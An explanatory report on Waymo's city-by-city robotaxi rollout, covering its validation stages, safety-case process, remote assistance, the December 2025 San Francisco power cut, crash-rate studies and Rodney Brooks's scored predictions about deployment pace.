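# Waymo's city-by-city robotaxi rollout as a precedent for the pace of AI deployment

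## Where has Waymo opened its driverless service, and by what steps?

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added cities a few at a time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cites this rollout as evidence that autonomous systems scale slowly even once they work. Others cite it as a model of careful, staged release that AI companies should copy.

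Waymo's cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. Each fleet stays inside a geofence, a mapped boundary that the cars will not cross. The geofence is the most visible part of the operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather that engineers built the driving system to handle. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith et al., 2020) explains that the software accepts no pick-up point, destination or route outside its geographic limits. This makes the system Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, the engineering society whose definitions the industry uses. Level 4 means that no human needs to take over as long as the car stays inside its operational design domain.

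Two kinds of people still support the software. A safety driver is a trained employee who sits behind the wheel during testing, ready to take over. A remote assistant sends advice or instructions to a driverless car when it requests help. Waymo's remote assistants can confirm what the sensors have picked up, add context, or tell a car to pull over and stop, but they cannot steer it. According to Webb and colleagues, the software needs no remote help for anything safety-critical or urgent. A filing that Waymo made with California regulators about a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 describes a borderline case. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. That request concerns safety, although the car is stationary and can wait for the answer.

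### Chronology and size

Neither Waymo nor Alphabet publishes regular figures for the size of the service, so the available numbers come from scattered announcements. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week when it raised $16 billion in February. Oh, writing for Sherwood News, reported the company's later figure of 500,000, up from 50,000 in May 2024. The official number has hardly changed since. The forecasting site FutureSearch, which compiles such statements, notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls and that a Waymo spokesperson repeated "over half a million trips each week" on 17 November 2026. Only outside estimates are available for individual cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces a set by Bloomberg from the start of September.

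The dates below for San Francisco and Los Angeles are when Waymo let anyone ride; it had carried invited riders in both cities earlier. The 2026 dates are when Waymo took its first public riders, most of them by invitation.

| Date | What opened | Fleet, area or paid rides | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project | – | – |
| 2016 | The project becomes Waymo, a company under Alphabet | – | – |
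| October 2020 | Phoenix: driverless rides for the public | 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week early that year, 5 to 10 percent of them driverless | Webb and colleagues |
| June 2024 | San Francisco, to everyone | 50,000 paid rides a week in May | Oh |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles, to everyone | – | – |
| March 2025 | Austin, through the Uber app | 250,000 paid rides a week in April | FutureSearch |
| June 2025 | Atlanta, through the Uber app | – | – |
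| November 2025 | First public freeway rides, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix | More than 3,000 vehicles in December | Oh |
| January 2026 | Miami | More than 400,000 rides a week across six areas in February | Waymo |
| 24 February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 500,000 paid rides a week in late March | FutureSearch |
| By April 2026 | Nashville | – | – |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Denver: a few dozen cars, about 60 square miles | Herger |
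| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | – | – |
| November 2026 | Latest figures | 4,488 vehicles, more than 500,000 trips a week | FutureSearch |

Waymo's services vary widely in size from city to city. Bloomberg estimated that San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars over some 330 square miles, Los Angeles more than 900 over about 120, and Phoenix, the oldest service, more than 500 over nearly 350. It estimated that Houston had more than 50 cars. Service areas also keep growing after a city opens. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area in one week of October. But CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) concedes to the company's critics that no fleet covers the whole of its city, let alone the suburbs.

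Going by its openings, Waymo had driverless service in 15 cities in late autumn 2026, though reports disagree on the number. Quartz (2026) listed 11 in July. Three more opened on 1 September, making 14, the number in Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Las Vegas made 15 two weeks later. The research firm Sacra still gave 14 on 4 November, apparently repeating the September count. Herger, who writes a blog on automated driving, gave 13 on the day of the September openings, but his *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* (2026) gave 15 the same day, and his *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) gave 16. The 13 looks like a mistake, while his two higher counts would make sense if he split the San Francisco Bay Area in two, where Waymo's own list has one entry.

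"Open" is a looser word than "city". Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that anyone could now hail a ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but Waymo had only begun to admit people gradually from a sign-up list. Waymo's own *From the road* (2026), dated 8 July, described a network of over ten cities where anyone could download the app and ride. Dallas and Houston did not open to everyone until August, and San Antonio opened later still, so the true number on 8 July was at most eight.

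### The steps of opening a city

Waymo starts in a new place with manual driving, then moves to automated driving with a safety driver, and then to driverless operation. Webb and colleagues set out this fixed order in 2020, and Waymo has since divided the driverless stage into smaller steps.

Waymo starts in a new city by mapping it. Employees drive the cars manually while sensors record lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, and engineers learn how much the city differs from the ones they know. Some cities differ little. Waymo described driving in Las Vegas, for example, as "familiar—similar to cities where we already operate" when it announced the city in *From the road* (2025).

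Next, the software drives while a safety driver watches. The aim is to find local situations that the software handles badly, and every takeover leaves a record of one.

Meanwhile, engineers use those records in simulation. They rerun either a whole drive or only the part after the safety driver took over. They model what other road users would have done if the software had kept control, and they grade the severity of any resulting collision. From many such reruns, Waymo predicts a collision rate at each level of severity and compares it with a benchmark for human drivers on similar roads. It also estimates how often the software would break traffic rules or fail to finish a trip. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that nobody can be sure how a pedestrian or another driver would have reacted.

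Waymo then removes the safety driver. It examines this change in the most detail because no one in the car can catch a mistake anymore, and if a component fails, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. The first passengers are employees. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that driverless rides in that city began in July 2026 with Alphabet employees only. Employee rides test parts of a taxi service that an empty car cannot, such as finding the passenger, choosing a place to stop and answering a call for help from the back seat.

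Waymo next opens the service to invited members of the public. Korosec (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities*, described how this worked in the four cities that opened in February. Selected people who had downloaded the app received an invitation, more joined on a rolling basis, and eventually anyone could ride. Invitations let Waymo keep demand within the limits it has set on cars and miles, but this stage can still be large. Nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas by the time Waymo dropped the list there on 4 August.

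Waymo follows the same steps when it adds a new type of road in a city where its service is already open. In that August announcement, it promised driverless testing on Dallas freeways, "the final step before offering these routes to public riders". Waymo first offered freeway rides only to paying customers who had turned on a freeway preference in the app, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* dates that launch to November 2025; a year later Waymo withdrew the rides.

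Waymo's expansion also depends on state permits. California requires two sets. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the driving, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service, including whether the company may charge fares. Waymo needs approval from both agencies to enlarge its geofence. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger deployment area, which reached south to San Diego, and Waymo then had to ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for it. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) dates that request to 28 January and shows that it also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo opened to public riders in San Diego a little over nine months after the DMV's decision. It had earlier gone through the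 same two approvals for more of the peninsula south of San Francisco, as its *Advice Letter Summary Cover Sheet* (2025) records. Arizona, where the service started, has no such two-agency process and relies largely on the company's written certification that its cars comply with the law.

### How Waymo decides that a city may move up

The permits leave most of the judgement to Waymo. According to the 2020 account, the company holds a readiness review before it introduces any new software version, makes a major hardware change, removes the safety driver or significantly enlarges the operational design domain. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", a term from automotive engineering that reflects the fact that no driving is free of risk. If the review does not establish readiness, Waymo delays the step.

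Three years later, in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explained how Waymo builds its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case pairs each acceptance criterion, which states what has to be true, with a validation target, the value that would show it. They sort the hazards into architectural ones (the vehicle, its sensors and computers), behavioural ones (how the software drives) and operational ones (everything around the car, including remote assistance). They then check whether the criteria together amount to "safe" and whether each test is rigorous enough to support the conclusions drawn from it. A missed target delays approval. They call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it does not include the safety case itself.

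The fullest account is Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, which lists the twelve criteria that a release has to satisfy. Six concern how the car drives:

- **Collision avoidance:** in test scenarios where another road user causes the danger, the software must reach minimum scores against a model driver. Waymo's own model is sober and has its eyes on the conflict.
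- **Predicted collision risk:** collisions per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human benchmark.
- **Impeded progress:** how often cars stop where they should not, crawl, or strand themselves until someone fetches them.
- **Rules of the road:** scores in set scenarios, and rates of violations on real or simulated roads.
- **Vulnerable road users:** conduct near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
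- **High severity:** performance in the situations most likely to injure someone badly, and the rate at which engineers are still discovering new ones.

The other six are system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management and field safety. They mainly cover whether the engineers have found, rated and resolved the known hazards, vulnerabilities and bugs, and whether they would notice new ones after launch.

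The owner of each test method then judges its results and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board, which approved the targets beforehand, makes the decision.

Besides approving or rejecting the release, the board decides which conditions the software may drive in (denser fog, for example), how quickly it spreads through the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how to divide that mileage among cities. Favarò and colleagues use rain to explain the last of these. The same range of rainfall may be in scope everywhere, but if one city's weather is less certain than another's, the same software carries a different risk there, and the board can allot that city fewer miles. So a city can be open while its mileage is limited, which a list of launch dates would not show.

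Outsiders cannot really tell how strict this process is. The 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, on the ground that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. No criterion formally outranks another, and the final weighing is qualitative, although the paper mentions that single events have in the past blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way. Different people write the safety case and run the tests, but they all work for Waymo. The company brought in the German testing firm TÜV SÜD, whose audits, Waymo (2025) reported, found its safety case programme and remote assistance in line with industry guidance. The audits covered policies and procedures and included staff interviews and a site visit of several days, but they did not re-examine the decision on any particular city. The other outside check comes after launch, when, according to Waymo's *Safe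 to Deploy* (2025), crash data show whether the predictions came true.

### Phoenix and the 2026 cities compared

Comparing the dates gives some idea of how much faster Waymo now moves through the sequence. Denver and San Diego went through the later stages together, and San Diego has a date for the last stage.

| Stage | Phoenix | Denver and San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, no public riders | November 2017 | After 8 July 2026 |
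| Invited public riders | By early 2020 | 1 September 2026 |
| Everyone | October 2020 | By 21 October 2026 (San Diego) |

Waymo took 35 months in Phoenix to go from its first driverless cars to a service open to everyone. In San Diego it took at most 105 days, or three and a half months, so the driverless stages have shortened at least tenfold. The step from empty cars to invited riders took up to about 26 months in Phoenix and at most 55 days in Denver.

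The time Waymo spends working in a city before it removes the safety driver seems to have shrunk much less. Las Vegas is the best case for measuring this. Waymo announced the city on 3 November 2025 and began driverless rides eight months later, on 8 July 2026. In Phoenix, where testing started in 2016, the same stage took about a year and a half. Eight months may be an underestimate, since Waymo had been visiting Las Vegas for years before the announcement.

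The newer cities had an advantage in this comparison because Waymo had worked out the whole procedure in Phoenix, and every later city started with the software and experience that came from it. On the other hand, Waymo was also introducing a new vehicle, the Ojai, at the same time, and Las Vegas was the first city to open with a mostly Ojai fleet.

Not every stage follows the new timetable, either. Waymo limited service to invited riders for 161 days in Dallas and 177 in Houston. San Antonio admitted its first riders on the same February day but did not open to everyone until the autumn. Waymo also opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone that autumn, after a wait of at most seven weeks.

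## Does the rollout show that working autonomy spreads slowly?

Rodney Brooks used to direct MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions, with dates attached, about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Waymo has become the main test of his predictions about cars.

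*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) separates the speed of new research ideas from the speeds of hype, of large-scale deployment and of change in the world economy. Brooks thinks people confuse these speeds, so when they see ideas and hype moving fast, they expect deployment to keep up. A year earlier, Brooks (2025) argued that even software spreads slowly. Engineers meant IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, to replace the old one by about 2003, yet in 2024 the old one still carried over half of all traffic. He says businesses that work in the physical world are even more cautious, because a new technology can ruin them, and they want a very high return before they take that risk.

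He keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the start of 2026, and by his count none of those 18 had come true.

### The predictions and their score

Most of Brooks's dates take the form "no earlier than". Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before the date, which favours anyone who picks late dates. Brooks himself wondered in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) whether he deserved credit for saying that special freeway lanes for driverless cars would take years, when nobody was trying to build them.

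| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in October 2020; Brooks does not count it |
| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Right: Waymo reached 10 cities in February 2026, without the dual use |
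| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very probably right: Waymo is in 15 |
| A service in one major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | 2032 | San Francisco, June 2024, unless remote help rules it out |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open: Waymo has no public service in either |

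The 2032 prediction matters most, because Waymo did in six and a half years what Brooks had expected to take at least fourteen. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like this". He withheld full credit because remote staff help the cars and the cars are more limited than a human driver in where they will stop.

Brooks has since applied a looser rule to one of his predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, he agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50 cities, and then declared that prediction correct a year and a half early. But if he applied the same rule to the whole list, the 2032 prediction would be wrong by more than seven years and the 2021 one by under three months. He could still object that the 2020 Phoenix service ran in the suburbs and gave very few rides. Under the strict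 rule all his dates hold, but only because no service in the country qualifies.

The 50-city prediction looks safe under either rule. In January 2026 Brooks expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten by the end of the year, and reasoned that it would then have to quintuple in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo reached ten by late February and 15 by mid-September, so it now has to grow only 3.3-fold. That still means adding 35 cities in 2027, almost three a month, after adding ten in the whole of 2026. Literally counting the 100 biggest municipalities would raise Waymo's total a little, since it already serves San Jose and some Phoenix suburbs on that list.

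In January 2025, Brooks also wrote that Waymo had two years to win enough business, with profit in sight, to justify raising the "stupendous amounts of money" needed to serve every large city. If it failed, he thought large-scale use of remotely assisted cars would be dead for a decade or two. With a month left, Waymo has met the funding part of that test by raising $16 billion in February. Nobody outside the company can tell whether profit is in sight.

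### How fast the service is growing

Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025. Eighteen months later it recalled 4,488 to fix software faults, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took that to be the whole fleet. On that count, the fleet tripled, growing 108 percent a year and doubling about every eleven months.

Brooks admits that the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, which he calculates as growth of 38 percent a year and calls very high for any complex technology. Waymo's fleet has grown almost three times as fast. However, this comparison makes Waymo's growth look more impressive than it should, because SpaceX kept up its rate for eight years and because Brooks was measuring cumulative launches, while fleet size measures the number of vehicles in use.

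Waymo's growth also seems to have slowed. In June, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reported an earlier recall, which gives a midpoint for the fleet's size. Up to then the fleet had been growing by roughly 140 percent a year. From June to November the annual rate was between 30 and 45 percent, depending on how close to 4,000 the June figure was. That is about the pace of Falcon 9. Five months is a short period, and Waymo was changing to a new vehicle during it, but the company's official ride count has also barely moved since March.

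Waymo still accounts for a tiny share of American driving. Its cars drove just over four million miles a week in February 2026. Americans drive almost nine billion miles a day, according to a *Washington Post* report that Brooks quotes, so Waymo accounted for about one mile in 16,000. The first 127 million driverless miles, on which Waymo bases its safety claims, equal about twenty minutes of American driving. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year from its February level, it would reach one percent of the total in a little over seven years. At Falcon 9's growth rate, it would take almost sixteen.

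Waymo's service is growing quickly, but its share of the market is rising slowly. Brooks is right that a working robotaxi has not changed how Americans travel, and on these numbers it will not do so before the 2030s. He has less evidence that deployment is slow once a system works, since most of the seventeen years since Google started the project went into getting the cars to drive safely without anyone in them.

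### How much the cars depend on people

Brooks doubts that the system works in the sense everyone meant in 2018. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo-style cars reportedly got human input every one to two miles, and a year later that people believed it was "every few miles". He names no source for either figure. Earlier, when Waymo's rival Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, he wrote that one must assume the same of Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise.

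In November 2025 Brooks also saw what looked like a remote intervention. On the steep street outside his house, an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out of the back. Each time, Brooks walked toward the car to make it back off. Eventually it turned partway round, paused, and left uphill, and he inferred that a remote assistant had told it where to go.

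Waymo gave its fullest account of remote assistance in a letter of 17 February 2026, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published with other companies' replies to an inquiry. About 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. Waymo wrote that requests for help per mile were falling and that the software resolved the "vast majority" of them before anyone answered. It did not give the number of requests, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies in the inquiry for refusing to disclose theirs.

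The staffing figure allows a rough check on Brooks's claims. With 70 people on duty around the clock, assistants work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. If each car sent a request every three miles, each assistant would receive one about every 32 seconds. At Brooks's earlier figure of one to two miles, the interval would be 10 to 20 seconds. Those rates sound implausible for people who also deal with collisions and tow trucks. However, Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds, and if most requests lapse before anyone answers, a request every few miles remains possible.

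By the same figures, 11,760 hours of remote assistance spread over 400,000 trips a week come to less than two minutes a trip, including idle time. In March 2025, Brooks forecast in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the rate of human intervention would decide whether self-driving taxis make a profit. Testing that forecast would require both the intervention rate and Waymo's accounts. But two minutes of an assistant's time costs little compared with a driver's wages for the whole trip, so remote advice alone is unlikely to make the business unprofitable. Brooks has a stronger case if he counts the other workers he lists, who include the agents who talk to passengers, the gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a customer left open, and the staff who clean and charge the cars. Waymo has published no figure for that labour per mile.

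Whether cars that get remote help count as autonomous depends partly on the definition. Brooks says that Level 4 was supposed to mean something more. Waymo replies that its software can reject what the remote assistants suggest. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that robotaxis will keep their remote assistants, and that what matters is whether car and assistant together are safe enough.

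### The San Francisco power cut

The clearest evidence that the cars depend on human staff comes from 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo told regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. their requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

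Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day in the affected area. Ordinary congestion caused some of those stops, and after over 96 percent of them the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, up to 64, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

The city's transport agency gave a harsher account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which lists 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city had records of emergency crews moving at least four cars themselves, while Waymo knew of only two.

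Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems partly right, since the cars could recognise a dark signal and Waymo had too few people to confirm it. But Waymo had chosen to make the software request confirmation. An outage makes hundreds of cars send these requests at once, which can overwhelm a staff large enough for an ordinary Saturday, and a larger fleet makes the peak higher. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell the cars that a whole district has lost power, so that they send fewer. To Brooks, this looks like removing a safety check because the company could not staff it. It might equally mean that the software no longer needed the check, which is how Waymo presents the change. Only the cars' behaviour in the next large outage would show which interpretation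 is right.

### Why disengagement reports do not answer the question

California's annual disengagement reports, which some of Brooks's critics cite against him, do not count the times a remote assistant answers a question. According to the California DMV, a disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or some other concern, and a remote assistant answering a question does not take control. The thousands of miles that Waymo's test cars go between reported disengagements can therefore include remote help.

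The reports also leave out Waymo's public rides, because the California DMV does not require reports on driving done under a deployment permit. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, gives Waymo's California test mileage for 2025 as 3,346,708 miles, less than the company's whole driverless fleet drove in a single week of February 2026. Claims Journal (2020) quoted Waymo as saying that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into what the company's system can do.

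According to the law firm Covington (2026), California's new reporting rules require companies to report failures in the driving system, immobilised vehicles and collisions, depending on the permit. Reports of immobilised vehicles should show how often cars get stuck, which is close to what Brooks wants to know, but they won't include every request that an assistant resolves in seconds.

### What has held Waymo back

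Waymo's slow start is evidence about autonomy if the cause was software that could not handle enough of what happens on a road, but evidence about the taxi business if the cause was a lack of cars, money or permission.

Software is the likelier explanation for the slow pace of the early years. Arizona's rules were too light to account for the 35 months in Phoenix, and a lack of money can't account for them either, since Alphabet could afford more cars than Waymo was using. The remaining explanation is that rare situations were difficult to handle, and that it took time to show the cars could handle them. Rare situations still limit where the cars can go. In November 2026, Waymo withdrew freeway rides because its cars had entered closed lanes, even though it had the cars and paying customers for those rides. Rivers reported at the end of the month that Waymo had no final remedy.

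Validation no longer seems to limit the number of cities, however. Each city takes months of preparation, but Waymo prepares many at once and opened four on a single day in February. Permits have mattered less than people tend to assume. San Diego opened on the same day as Denver and Tampa, even though California requires two approvals. Regulators have more power to stop a service than to slow its preparation, as California showed when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) dates that ban to only days before the November recalls.

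Capital has limited Waymo's rivals more than Waymo. General Motors closed Cruise after spending $10 billion, citing the time and cost of scaling up and growing competition. This helps explain why the pace of robotaxi deployment in America depends largely on Waymo. Local politics has not stopped Waymo so far. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that gig drivers and Teamsters members wanted self-driving cars off the streets. Waymo also apologised over the power cut at a city hearing, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Yet San Francisco has Waymo's largest fleet. A shortage of remote staff limited Waymo on one bad evening, but a team of 70 is not hard to expand.

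Vehicles are a more serious constraint. In May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars and planned to build 2,000 more, so anything much beyond 3,500 cars had to come from its new model, the Ojai. Since then it has added about 2,000 cars a year on average. Opening in 35 new cities with 50 cars each, roughly what Houston has, would take 1,750 cars and leave only about 250 of a year's additions for existing services. Giving those cities fleets the size of San Francisco's would take about 42,000 cars, more than nine times as many as Waymo owns. Waymo can therefore supply many cities with small fleets or a few with large ones, and it has mostly chosen to open with small fleets.

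Even this does not quite show that the supply of cars limits the rollout. Houston may have about 50 cars because Waymo has no more to send, or because the Safety Board has capped the driving there. Waymo does not publish its caps. Brooks's claim that autonomy spreads slowly even after it works depends on the shortage of cars being the reason. If the reason is a cap, Waymo itself does not yet consider the software ready for more driving.

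## Has opening in stages kept the service safe?

Brooks sees Waymo's slow pace as a sign of how hard the technology is, while other writers credit the company for choosing it. In a January 2024 column that Advisor Perspectives republished, Dave Lee of Bloomberg Opinion argued that Waymo had earned its lead by being more careful than its rivals, and that companies rushing ahead with AI should take note. Saahil Desai made a similar case in *The Atlantic* in October 2025.

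### Uber, Cruise and the case for caution

The argument rests mainly on what happened to two competitors. Uber's managers saw self-driving cars as a threat to the company's existence and, according to whistleblowers, hurried to build their own. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was distracted. Uber later sold its self-driving programme.

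Cruise, which General Motors controlled, put cars without safety drivers on San Francisco's streets in December 2020, before Waymo did. By the end of 2022 it was testing in three cities, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was telling investors about exponential growth. In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her 20 feet at 7 miles an hour as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after officials concluded that the company had withheld the footage of the dragging. Vogt resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

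Waymo moved more slowly than Uber and Cruise and outlasted both, but three companies are a very small sample, and they differed in more than speed. Waymo had started earlier and had Alphabet's money behind it. Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it told regulators, and a slower company could have misled them too. Uber's fatal crash happened with a safety driver on board, in the stage that is supposed to protect the public while the software improves. Cruise also went through stages, and California's two agencies had approved both its driverless passenger service and Waymo's. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how seriously each company took its stages than of the value of having them.

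Tesla doesn't fit the lesson very well either. Lee criticises it for selling Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, from 2014, and cites a *Washington Post* count of 736 crashes and 17 deaths in which Autopilot was a factor. Tesla is still in business despite that record. Caution may well have saved lives at Waymo, but companies that operate without it do not reliably lose out in the market.

### What the crash records show

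Crash rates are better evidence of safety than a company's survival. The largest peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers every rider-only mile, meaning those with no human driver in the car, through January 2025. The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and the mileage comes from Waymo.

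To build the human benchmark, the researchers took police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates and divided them by the estimated miles people drive there. They included only comparable vehicles and road types, which at that time excluded freeways. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because either vehicle in a collision between two human drivers could have been a Waymo. They also adjusted for minor injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and for Waymo's cars spending much of their time in dense districts, where everybody crashes more often.

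Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the benchmark on all three measures: crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The biggest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where there were 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). There were also significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly worse than the benchmark.

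Waymo has since published figures covering many more miles. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company now claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury.

Critics fairly point out that the researchers work for Waymo. The crash reports are public, but outsiders have to trust the company for the mileage. A study with the insurer Swiss Re offers a partial check, although Waymo staff co-wrote it too. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compares liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Unlike crash counts, liability claims also partly reflect fault.

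In the same study, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when Waymo was compared only with recent car models, which helps answer the complaint that the human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment. The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it a reasonable benchmark for whether replacing the drivers actually on the road would reduce injuries, but the wrong one for whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

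The correction for unreported crashes also favours Waymo, because it raises the human rate. NHTSA's researchers have estimated that police do not record about 32 percent of injury crashes. If Waymo's 82 percent reduction depends on that correction, removing it would shrink the human benchmark to 68 percent of its size and the reduction to about 74 percent. The change is noticeable but does not put the conclusion in doubt.

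Robotaxis also often drive empty, and an empty car has no passengers to injure, which should lower Waymo's injury rate even if its cars drove no better than a person. Empty driving should matter much less for airbag crashes, which depend mostly on how hard the collision was, and those fell sharply too. Overall, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets.

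### Why the death rate is still unknown

Deaths are too rare for the same method to work yet. The US had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA, and the rate has fallen slightly since. Over 200 million miles, roughly the scale of Waymo's record, a fleet with the 2024 national death rate would be expected to have 2.4 deaths.

Even if that fleet had no deaths in 200 million miles, the result would not pass the usual 5 percent test, because the chance of it happening by luck is e^(−2.4), or about 9 percent. Passing would take 250 million miles without a death.

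By late 2025, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, and in both someone else hit the Waymo. Two deaths in 200 million miles give a rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6. The true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth of the national average to about three times that average.

Even if Waymo's cars were involved in half as many deaths per mile as the national average, showing this would take about a billion miles. At the average rate, twelve deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of six or fewer would be just under 5 percent. At the four million miles a week the fleet drove in February 2026, going from 200 million miles to a billion would take almost four years. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways and counts each death once, while Waymo's total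 includes any fatal crash one of its cars was in.

Serious injuries are now common enough to measure, and it would be surprising if deaths moved in the opposite direction on the same streets. That would be less surprising on freeways, where speeds are higher and most of the published record contains little evidence.

### The freeway withdrawal

Waymo moved onto freeways slowly. Lee's column was prompted by Waymo's announcement that it planned to start driverless freeway driving in Phoenix "soon", but public riders had to wait another 22 months, until November 2025. CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities* reported that the cars used the same software and sensors on freeways as in the city, with extra testing in simulation and on closed courses.

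Five months later, the cars began driving into roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Waymo began its review on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway driving, then recalled 3,871 vehicles in June |
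| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew everywhere |

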